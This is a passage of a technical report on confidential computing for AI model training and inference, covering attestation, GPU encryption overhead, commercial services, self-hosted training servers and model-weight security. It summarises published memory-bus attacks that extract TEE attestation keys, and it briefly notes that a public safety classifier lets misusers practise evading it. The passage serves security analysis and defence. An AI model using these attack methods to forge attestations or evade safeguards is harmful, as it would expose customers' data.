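1. The processor encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to main memory, using a key that the host's operating system never holds. It also disables breakpoints and other debugging features inside the TEE, as Anthropic notes.
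2. While the software loads, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it, the measurement.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, which is the attestation. The manufacturer vouches for the signing key.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. Only if they match does it send data, or release the key to data that is already on the server.

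The measurement uses a hash function H, which turns any file into a short number that changes completely if one character of the file changes. For each component that loads, the hardware updates the measurement m:

new m = H(old m, H(component))

The final measurement depends on every component and their order, so altering the training program changes the measurement even if the rest of the system stays the same.

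A dishonest provider could replay an old report, so the customer sends a random number for the processor to include in the new one. The report also contains a public key that the TEE has just created. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, Stanford, 2025) describes a chat protocol that uses a new key for each session, so someone who later steals a long-term key can't read old conversations.

Fireworks' customers can already keep the key to their stored datasets in their own cloud account. With attestation, that account could check which program is requesting the key as well as which company.

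The customer still needs to know that the expected program is trustworthy, because a program that copied all its data to the provider would also have a valid measurement.

### One request to a confidential GPU

Language models run mostly on GPUs, so protecting the main processor isn't enough. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell, according to NVIDIA's white paper. The customer now has two reports to check, one from the processor and one from the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system in which the GPU releases its session keys only after these checks succeed.

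The customer's machine then encrypts a prompt, which the provider's ordinary servers forward but can't read. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt in its private memory. The GPU can't read that memory, so the processor encrypts the prompt again and puts it in a shared staging area called the bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the prompt, decrypts it and runs the model. The answer goes back the same way.

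Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain which parts of this path the hardware encrypts:

| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between processor and GPU (PCIe) | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| The GPU's own memory | Not encrypted, but closed to the host | The same |
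| Links between GPUs (NVLink) | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

Asad and Grunseid describe the GPU's memory as encrypted too, but they don't include it among the encrypted boundaries they list and measure. That memory sits in the same package as the GPU, so it would be much harder for an attacker to tap than a separate memory module.

The switch that connects the GPUs can normally add up their partial results in transit. When NVLink is encrypted on Blackwell, the switch can't read those results, so the GPUs have to add them up themselves.

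### What inference costs

NVIDIA says confidential inference on Blackwell reaches up to 98 percent of normal performance. Other measurements range from almost no slowdown to more than twice the usual delay per token. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, Verma and Drean for Tinfoil, and Yin and Wang (2026) for Phala, all of which sell confidential computing.

| Measured by | Setup | Cost |
|---|---|---|
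| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, adapted software | Under 1% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, adapted software, long answers | About 3% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unmodified SGLang | 34 to 39% of throughput |
| Yin and Wang | Blackwell GPUs | 13 to 27% of throughput |
| Verma and Drean | Blackwell, adapted software | From about 1% more delay per token |
| Verma and Drean | Blackwell, unmodified vLLM | About 30% to over 100% more delay per token |

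The arithmetic on the GPU takes as long as before. The extra time comes from the encrypted links, and above all from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took about 12 microseconds longer. An unmodified vLLM server sent about 185 commands per step, where a step produces one token for each request in the batch:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

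The measured step time rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, almost exactly as predicted. A larger batch makes each step longer without adding many commands, so the same 2.2 milliseconds add proportionally less time.

The server can also record a sequence of commands once and replay it with a single command. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. In confidential mode, the main program stops and waits while each finished token is read, so another fix moves that work to a separate thread. Tools that read hidden states can't always use recorded commands, so they may still run with the full slowdown.

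*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a clear delay on a single Hopper GPU. It advises operators to measure each model separately, which seems right given how much the results above differ.

### Three services in use

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The servers use Apple's own chips. Apple publishes the software for each production release and records its measurement in a public log, and a device encrypts its request only to servers whose measurement is in the log. To run a version that spied on users, Apple would have to publish it or alter the check on users' devices. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now says that NVIDIA GPUs will help expand the service.

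Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 for similar work, using its own TPU chips. The user's device checks an attestation before it sends anything. At launch, though, the public evidence about the software was mainly Google's technical description and a review by the security firm NCC Group. The reviewers concluded that Google had strongly limited the exposure of user data unless the company as a whole decided otherwise, so the system offers useful protection against a rogue employee but much less against Google itself.

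Tinfoil sells access to open models on NVIDIA GPUs. It publishes its code, builds it automatically, and records the results in a transparency log that the customer's software checks. Tinfoil also says customers can verify on each request which weights the server is using. If that works, customers don't need statistical tests to find out whether the provider has swapped the model.

| Service | Who can inspect the server software | What the customer's device or software can check |
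|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Anyone, from the published releases | That the server runs a release in the public log |
| Google Private AI Compute, at launch | Google and the reviewers it hired | That the server has a valid attestation |
| Tinfoil's API | Anyone, from the published code | That the server runs the logged code and the stated weights |

In all three cases, the company that runs the server also writes the software that checks it. Tinfoil's customers are in the best position because they can review the checking code once and keep their own copy.

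### Training takes more than a protected chat

An inference server can discard a request once it has answered it, but a training service has to protect a dataset, a changing adapter and its checkpoints, sometimes for weeks.

Workshop Labs, a company that fine-tunes open models on customers' sensitive data, is building such a service on Tinfoil's TEEs. According to Tinfoil (2026), the training data enters the TEE encrypted, fine-tuning happens inside, and the resulting weights never leave. Workshop Labs also runs its login system and inference servers in TEEs, and says it can't read the data.

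Keeping the weights inside the protected hardware prevents an employee from copying an adapter that has memorised confidential records, but it also means customers have to keep using the service to run their model. Tinker, by contrast, lets customers download the adapter, but the provider can read their data.

0G, which runs a marketplace for computing power, lets customers download the adapters they train. Its training service follows a fixed sequence in which the customer uploads a dataset to a TEE, chooses a base model and some settings, and waits for an adapter. 0G records the adapter's hash on a blockchain, and the customer's software checks the downloaded file against it. The documentation tells customers to verify the attestation before they upload sensitive data, but its complete example program uploads the dataset without calling the verification function. Customers who copy the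 example would get little benefit from the hardware, because they wouldn't find out if the attestation was missing.

Verma and Drean say they worked with Workshop Labs to measure the overhead of training Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, but their published training figures are for smaller models. They report lost throughput, while Asad and Grunseid report time per step. The table converts all the figures to extra time because the two measures aren't directly comparable. A run that loses 32.3 percent of its throughput, for example, takes 48 percent longer.

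| Training run | GPUs | Extra time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, adapter only | 8 H200 (Hopper) | 48% | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 H200 (Hopper) | 22% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, adapter only | 8 B300 (Blackwell) | 42% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 B300 (Blackwell) | 27% | Verma and Drean |
| 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit | 8 B200 (Blackwell) | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
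| The same model, 8-bit | 8 B200 (Blackwell) | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | 8 B200 (Blackwell) | 11% | Asad and Grunseid |

Adapter training has the largest relative overhead because it does less arithmetic per step but needs many of the same commands. That is a drawback for a service like Tinker, which trains adapters. Tinker's machines train several customers' adapters in one cycle, which may spread the overhead over more work, but none of these measurements covers that case.

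All these runs fit on one machine with eight GPUs. Full training of a trillion-parameter model takes 64 B200s by Fireworks' figure, which implies eight such machines. GPUs in different machines can normally exchange data directly over the network, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through both machines' processors and the encrypted path to each GPU, which carries about 10 gigabytes per second. The gradients of a trillion weights, at two bytes each, come to 2 terabytes, or 31 gigabytes per GPU. Moving them off the GPUs once would take at least 3 seconds. The delay is much less serious for adapters because their gradients are far smaller.

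NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, supports TEEs that span several machines, according to Tinfoil (2026). A new standard called TDISP should let a GPU or network card exchange data directly with a protected virtual machine, without the bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid say hardware and driver support for TDISP had not yet shipped on the system they tested.

A TEE loses its memory when the machine restarts, so a long run has to store encrypted checkpoints on the provider's disks and retrieve the key later. If the key server accepts only the original measurement, a security update during the run locks the program out of its checkpoints. If the key server also accepts newer versions, someone has to decide which ones, and approving an unsafe version exposes everything the key protects.

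The provider could also return an old checkpoint instead of the latest. The old one would decrypt correctly, so encryption alone doesn't reveal the swap. To detect it, the program needs a record that the provider can't roll back, such as the latest checkpoint's number, kept by the customer.

### Reading keys from the memory bus

In 2025, three research groups, two of which shared members, broke trusted execution environments (TEEs) with cheap interposers, devices that sit between a server's memory module and its slot.

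| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and wrote memory that SGX protected |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from current Intel machines, and attacked AMD's SEV-SNP |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack that KU Leuven says needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers for Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap, and its equipment is available second-hand, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the WireTap researchers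 extracted the key within 45 minutes.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way the processors encrypt memory. If k is the key, a the memory address and d the data, then the stored ciphertext is

c = E(k, a, d)

The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. Suppose a program writes a 0 or a 1 to one address for each bit of a secret key. An attacker watching the memory bus sees only two different ciphertexts and can read the whole key after learning which one means 0. WireTap and TEE.fail essentially do this, using a dictionary of known ciphertexts. Battering RAM is more active, making two addresses lead to the same physical memory so the attacker can reach protected data through the wrong address.

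A number that changes at every write would prevent the repetition. Intel's SGX for ordinary PCs used such a number, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* calls it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

The stolen attestation keys do the most damage, because someone who has one can sign a report for any software. The TEE.fail researchers took keys from fully updated machines and used them to run GPU workloads outside a TEE while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. The GPU's report can be genuine in such an attack, but the attacker forges the processor's report, which the customer needs to know that the program controlling the GPU is protected.

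A dishonest provider could buy one machine, extract its signing key, and use that key to sign false reports for the servers its customers use, without opening those servers. This would work unless customers also check which machine they are connected to.

Intel says these attacks require direct access to the hardware. According to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that its products still don't defend against physical attacks of this type, and AMD took the same position. That exclusion is reasonable for customers who fear hackers, but it leaves customers who fear the provider without protection from physical attacks by the company with the easiest access to the machine. The risk is lower when the provider rents its servers from a large cloud company, because the provider's staff normally can't enter the data centre and would need help from someone who can.

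*TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation's trusted execution environments (TEEs) be endorsed by both the organisation and the chip's manufacturer. An outsider with a key from his own server would lack the organisation's endorsement. This should help less if the customer distrusts the organisation itself.

Some attacks on attestation use software alone and need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors this way. The researchers first ran their own code on the small security processor inside the chip, then exploited weak access control on the fuses that store the secret. AMD derives its attestation keys for different firmware versions from this secret, so an attacker who has it can forge proof that a machine runs updated firmware. The usual advice to reject machines with old firmware is therefore much less useful for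 this generation of processors.

### Why a short list of operations helps

With fixed operations, the same training program runs for every customer, so one group of experts can review it, and the provider can publish one measurement per release for all customers to check. If customers brought their own programs, each TEE would have a different measurement, and each customer would have to work out which one to expect. Customers can still use different loss functions, as long as those run on their own machines.

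Attestation would also give customers evidence that the server performed each training step correctly, so they wouldn't have to repeat the step on a rented GPU to check it. It could cover the whole training procedure for a ready-made job, while for low-level operations it would cover each operation and the customer's own script would determine their order. The controls that Thinking Machines described for Tinker in October 2026 don't include a TEE, so Tinker customers can't yet get this evidence.

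An API with few operations can still require a large program, because the measurement also covers the operating system, the GPU driver and the inference server. In October 2026, Tinfoil reported that it had replaced about a million lines of firmware with 300 lines of assembly code written for its own machines. Part of the complexity moved into the build process, where reviewers can examine the result before anyone runs it.

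A TEE does not stop attackers from exploiting flaws in the remaining code. A server running a version of vLLM with the prompt embeddings flaw would correctly attest to that version, and an attacker could still take over the process that holds the decrypted data. If customers share one TEE, only the program inside separates their data, and a mix-up like the one at ChatGPT in 2023 could still give one customer another's answer. Frequent updates repair such flaws, but reviewers have to read the new program each time.

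### What leaks out, and what the provider no longer sees

The provider still handles the encrypted messages. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* lists what the provider sees for each request: the addresses of both machines, the timing and size of packets, the number of input and output tokens, the model and the time. A provider could use this information to guess the topic of a conversation, much as a network observer does. Tinfoil protects its prompt cache with secrets held by the customers' software, a method similar to vLLM's salts.

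Other side channels come from the processor. The timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack that defeated SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. The hardware also can't prevent the provider from shutting down the service or deleting a customer's checkpoints.

Shutting out the provider makes misuse harder to detect. In Tinfoil's chat product, a safeguard model inside the TEE checks for misuse and reports only that a conversation broke the rules, without revealing the text or the type of violation. Tinfoil applies no such safeguards to its API or to the containers that customers such as Workshop Labs use for training. Nobody would notice a harmful training run in those containers unless the customer added checks.

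A provider of fixed training operations could do better, because it writes the program. The program could test each finished adapter for safety inside the TEE and block the export of any that fails. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an OpenAI talk, Tetali similarly argues that confidential computing can support strong safeguards without routine access by staff. But when the test wrongly rejects an adapter, the provider can't look at the data to find out why and has to ask the customer for it. Ordinary faults are also harder to investigate, because NVIDIA's profiling tools mostly don't work in confidential mode.

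The safeguard has to be open to inspection, or customers can't know what it reports. Even at one bit per conversation, a safeguard built to leak data could reveal a 16-character password over 128 conversations, using eight bits per character. Publishing the safeguard lets customers rule this out, but it also lets people who want to misuse the model practise evading it on their own computers.

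## Which guarantees change when the work moves to other machines?

A TEE is designed to keep the provider out of a machine that the provider still runs. A customer can instead run some or all of the job on other machines. That changes who can read the data, who can read the model's weights, and who has to fix flaws in the software.

### One job in four places

Suppose a software company wants to train a model to fix bugs in its private code. The prompts are bug reports with the relevant code, the reward code is the company's test suite, and the tool environment is a sandbox where the model can edit a copy of the program. The job also needs base weights, gradient computation and checkpoints. During final inference, the finished model fixes new bugs.

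On shared servers like Tinker's, the company keeps the test suite and the sandbox on its own machines, and the provider's machines handle everything else. A dedicated deployment divides the work the same way but reserves GPUs for the company. If the company uses its own cloud account, all seven parts run on machines that it rents and controls. A reward function that Amazon Bedrock calls in the company's account moves only one of the seven parts there. If the company uses its own hardware, all seven run on machines it owns.

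| Arrangement | Who can read the prompts and checkpoints | Who can read the base weights | Do other tenants matter? | Who must patch the training software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared provider servers | Customer and provider | Provider | Yes | Provider |
| Dedicated deployment | Customer and provider | Provider | Not on the GPUs, but perhaps in the systems around them | Provider |
| Customer's cloud account | Customer and, in principle, the cloud company | The same | Only as on any rented machine | Customer; the cloud company patches the host |
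| Customer's own hardware | Customer | Customer | Only the customer's own users | Customer, including drivers and firmware |

The table assumes closed base weights and no TEE. If the provider rents its servers, its cloud company also belongs in the first two rows. A provider may also manage its software inside a customer's cloud account. It then does the patching but may need access to the machines.

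The company doesn't have to move the whole job. If it trains on Tinker, then downloads the adapter and runs the finished model on its own GPUs, the provider sees the bugs used for training but none of the bugs the model fixes later. If the company instead generated only the training answers on its own GPUs, it would hide much less, because the provider would still need the prompts and answers to compute the gradients. That computation also requires the weights, so whoever controls the machine that runs it can normally read the prompts, answers and weights.

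### What a dedicated deployment separates

Anyscale, which sells a platform for AI computing, moved its customers from shared model access to dedicated instances in 2024. Its ready-made training service used the same API calls as OpenAI's, so customers could switch by changing little more than the address and key. According to Anyscale's *Fine-tuning API*, shared access to language models was to end on 1 August 2024, and customers would instead deploy models on their own instances and pay for GPUs by the second. Anyscale advertised this as a gain in customisation rather than security, but separate instances also prevent a customer's requests from sharing batches or a prefix cache with other customers' requests.

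However, a dedicated deployment may separate customers only while their requests are running on the GPU. The provider also checks the customer's key and queues the request before running it, then stores any checkpoint and writes a log entry. Dedicated GPUs would not have prevented the flaw at Replicate, which was in a shared queue, or ChatGPT's mix-up in 2023, which happened in shared connections to a data store.

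Since Fireworks AI uses the same training calls for both arrangements, a script that runs correctly there is no evidence of separate hardware.

A dedicated deployment can still have more than one tenant. Together AI lets a customer train several adapters at once on one reservation, each in its own session. If the customer is an agency that trains adapters for competing clients, those clients share hardware, and the agency has to isolate them from each other.

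The provider still decides what it will run on reserved machines and when to change the software. Together AI let customers upload arbitrary models to the first version of its dedicated endpoints, but on the second it accepts only fine-tuned variants of architectures it already serves, which reduces the unfamiliar code it has to trust. Customers have to upload their models again to move to the second version, and they can't restart a first-version endpoint once they stop it.

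### Private connections and storage locations

Customers can easily mistake two other features for isolation.

A private network connection keeps requests off the public internet on their way to the provider, but it protects only the route. Once they arrive, the requests can join the same queue and run on the same GPU as other customers' requests. The researchers who attacked Replicate did so from inside its network, so a victim with a private connection would have been just as exposed. A private connection could also help an attacker who is a customer, because a steadier route makes small differences in response time easier to measure.

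The other feature is storage in a chosen country. A promise to store data in Germany specifies where the disks are, but one disk can hold the files of a thousand customers. SAP's file stores were accessible without a password, and moving them to another country would not have changed that.

The provider may also store data in one place and process it in another. Fireworks AI reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, generated answers for reinforcement learning on three or four clusters around the world, using GPU capacity that Cursor's production traffic left free. A customer that must keep its data in one country therefore has to ask where the provider processes the data, as well as where it keeps checkpoints, logs and backups.

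### Self-hosted servers that accept Tinker's calls

A customer can leave Thinking Machines' servers without rewriting its training script. Five days after Tinker's launch, Moritz and Griggs (2025) released SkyRL tx, an experimental open-source server that accepts Tinker's calls. By February 2026, Griggs, Moritz and Tang (2026) had announced that any script written for Tinker would run unchanged on the user's own GPUs. SkyRL (2026) made self-hosted Tinker servers one of the three main themes of its July release. Similar servers include TuFT, Together AI's xorl, and Twinkle, which comes from Alibaba's model library, ModelScope.

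SkyRL tx was built to share hardware much as Tinker does. One program receives all users' requests, and a database tracks models and checkpoints and also serves as the job queue. An engine then combines requests from different users into batches. Each engine loads one base model and can attach many adapters to it.

Tinker's projects, roles and audit log belong to the service that Thinking Machines built around the calls, not to this design, so a compatible server has them only if its developers reimplement them. The next table compares how the four projects handle users. It draws on Moritz and Griggs's November 2025 instructions for SkyRL, TuFT's project page, Together AI's *Client SDK Overview*, and ModelScope's *Tinker Client* and *Training as a Service* pages.

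| Project | Key in the example | What the developers describe |
|---|---|---|
| SkyRL | `dummy` | Separate adapters on a shared base model |
| TuFT | `local-dev-key` | Many users on one server; the operator can set up authentication |
| xorl | None; the client can read one from a setting | A key for authentication, but no rules for separating users |
| Twinkle | `EMPTY_API_KEY` | Required keys, isolated data and weights, and separate checkpoint storage for each tenant |

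These keys are placeholders for people trying the software out. SkyRL's launch command didn't set a key for the server to compare with `dummy`, so the server probably accepted any key at that time. Later versions may differ.

ModelScope makes the strongest claims. It says every request needs a valid key, which seems to conflict with an example that uses `EMPTY_API_KEY`, unless the requirement applies mainly to the service ModelScope hosts, where customers log in with a token from their ModelScope account. ModelScope's example configuration for self-hosted servers accepts connections from every network the machine is on, and the example client uses an unencrypted address. This does little harm on a laptop behind a firewall, but on a machine with a public address, strangers might be able to use the server, and anyone on the route could read the prompts.

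### Separate adapters don't make separate accounts

ModelScope's *Multi-Tenancy Training* (2026) uses "complete isolation" to mean that each tenant has its own adapter weights, optimizer and loss function. This keeps one tenant's gradients out of another's adapter, but it doesn't determine whether one tenant is allowed to open another's checkpoint.

To keep users out of each other's checkpoints, the server has to check who owns each one. Without that check, anyone who can guess a checkpoint's address may be able to reach it. One xorl example uses `xorl://default/weights/step_42`, and someone who knew the pattern could try the first 1,000 steps with 1,000 requests. TuFT's example address contains a long identifier, which has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values if it was generated at random. But even a long identifier doesn't help if the server shows every user the full list of checkpoints. The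 xorl client has calls to list checkpoints and delete them by name, so an operator should test both from a second account before inviting anyone else.

Some calls affect the whole server. Together AI's *API Reference* includes `/sleep`, which moves the model off the GPU to free memory, and a call that disconnects an inference server. These calls are useful when one person runs everything, but on a shared server, any user with access to them could interrupt everyone's work. A proxy in front of the server can block them for ordinary users and check each person's key.

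*MinT* (2026) describes a Tinker-compatible managed service with a separate layer of this kind. The layer validates each call and finds the right adapter or checkpoint before passing the work to a machine with the base model loaded. Its main purpose is to keep retries accurate by recording which adapter produced which answer. It would also be the natural place to check ownership, because every call passes through it.

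Other self-hosted software also leaves access control to the operator. NVIDIA's *RL Implementation Guide* warns that the server used to administer each inference engine has no login, and tells operators to restrict network access to it. LocalAI's *Fine-tuning* describes a training service that also has no login by default, and therefore refuses reward code sent with a request unless the operator enables that feature. LocalAI limits which Python functions the code can use, but warns that these limits don't isolate it from the machine. Enabling the feature therefore lets users run their own code on the machine, which fixed operations were meant to prevent.

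Users who don't trust each other can have separate servers, though each server then needs its own copy of the base model.

### The customer becomes the maintainer

Someone who runs xorl also has to keep its dependencies up to date. Together AI lists PyTorch, a web server, the Transformers library and the Python version of ZeroMQ as key ones. The inference processes described earlier used ZeroMQ to send each other unsafe messages. Using ZeroMQ doesn't make xorl vulnerable, but if someone finds a similar flaw in xorl, each operator has to install the fix, whereas a hosted provider could fix it once for all its users.

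Updates can be awkward in young projects. TuFT 0.1.9 needed a temporary workaround to install from PyPI, and two newer versions followed. SkyRL introduced a new inference system in version 0.2.0 and removed the old one in 0.3.0, so users who still depended on the old system had to change their setup to use the latest release.

A "self-hosted" server can run on someone else's hardware. TuFT offers scripts for running its server on Modal or Lambda Cloud, which rent out GPUs. The prompts then go to a cloud company, even though the customer chose and installed the software. An adapter can also leave a self-hosted server through an ordinary call. For example, Twinkle's client can publish checkpoints to ModelScope's library.

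These burdens may be worth accepting for a company with good administrators and very sensitive data, because the company gains control over who can reach the data and can keep using a model after a provider retires it. A small team with no one to install patches might well be safer on a shared service, if it can accept that the provider sees its data.

### The provider's weights move in the other direction

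The examples from all four projects use Qwen models, whose weights are public. With a closed model, the same move would protect the customer's data but expose the provider's weights. The software company could keep its code on its own machines only if the provider delivered the model to it, and anyone with administrator access to those machines could then copy the model.

OpenAI gave the provider's side of this conflict in October 2023. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes the company as saying that it distributed the weights of its proprietary models only to Microsoft. It offered its most capable models through an API to keep control of the weights.

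*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes how a company could defend model weights. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five levels of protection. The first should stop amateurs, the third criminal groups and disloyal employees, and the fifth the most important operations of the most capable states. RAND thought that no company could reach the fifth level at the time.

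From the third level on, nobody reads the weights directly, including staff who are authorised to work with them. The company has three ways to let people work with the model:

- They can use a few functions that the security team has reviewed. RAND suggests text input with tokens or logits as output for the public. Trusted researchers would get a forward pass and a backward pass.
- They can run any code next to the weights, but the machine limits how much data can leave.
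- They can work freely in a room whose computers have no outside connection and where nobody may bring in or take out storage devices.

The functions for trusted researchers closely resemble what a training service sells. They accept embeddings and return the final layer's output, then accept gradients for that layer and return gradients for the inputs. Tinker's custom losses use a similar exchange of logprobs and derivatives, but anyone with an account can call them. A company that followed RAND's advice for a closed model would have to screen its training customers or give them less output.

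RAND also warns that reviewed code can be easy to abuse. A function that returns one weight at a time exposes the whole model if called often enough. A function that accepts any loss and returns its value has the same flaw, because a user could write a loss whose value is one of the weights. Tinker's ordinary custom losses avoid this because they never run on the machines that hold the weights.

How much protection an output limit gives depends on the size of the model. At RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes per hour, a thief could take about 3.5 gigabytes in a year, or 0.35 percent of a one-terabyte model. RAND also suggests that approved researchers could each get a quota of 1 gigabyte per month. Because a thief might accept a compressed copy, RAND advises counting only 4 bits per weight. If the one-terabyte model has 16-bit weights, the compressed copy is 250 gigabytes, and one researcher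 would need almost 21 years to take it under that quota. An intruder with fifty accounts, RAND's example of a maximum, would need only five months. The quota therefore protects much better against a single dishonest employee than against an intruder who controls the whole team's accounts.

Other rules at this level limit where a provider can put its model. Machines that hold the weights may not be shared with other organisations, so the provider can't rent part of a cloud company's server. No third-party service may have access to the weights, and that is hard to reconcile with installing them in a customer's cloud account unless a TEE shields them there. RAND's fourth level calls for confidential computing, though RAND considered the technology not ready for production in mid-2024.

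These rules protect the provider but not its customers. They cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, so a company could meet every requirement of RAND's third level and still read all the training data that customers send. They also don't apply to a model whose weights are already public.

The experts disagreed most sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Under RAND's benchmark, up to 50 people may enter the isolated room and no more than 20 may copy the weights. RAND expects narrower interfaces to ease the dispute, since researchers who can do their work through a few reviewed functions don't need either kind of access.
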